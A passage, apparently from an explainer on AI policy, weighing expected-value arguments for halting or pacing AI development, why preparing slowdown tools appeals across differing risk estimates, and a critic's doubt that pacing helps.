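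The results depend heavily on the made-up figures. Someone who counts all future generations would put the loss far above $1,000 trillion and support the halt at a much lower probability. If the loss were infinite, every precaution that helped at all would be worth any price, so the calculation is useful only if the loss is finite. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would add the delayed cures to the cost of a halt.

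This may be why *Pacing the Frontier* attracted people who disagree about so much. Developing the tools for a slowdown requires giving up far less than slowing down does, and it lets governments wait for better evidence before deciding whether to use them. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% can both want that option and still disagree about when to use it.

Experts may also disagree about whether a precaution would work. If Sawyer is right to worry that deliberate pacing does more harm than good, it could remove none of the risk or add to it, and then even someone who puts the risk at 20% should oppose it.
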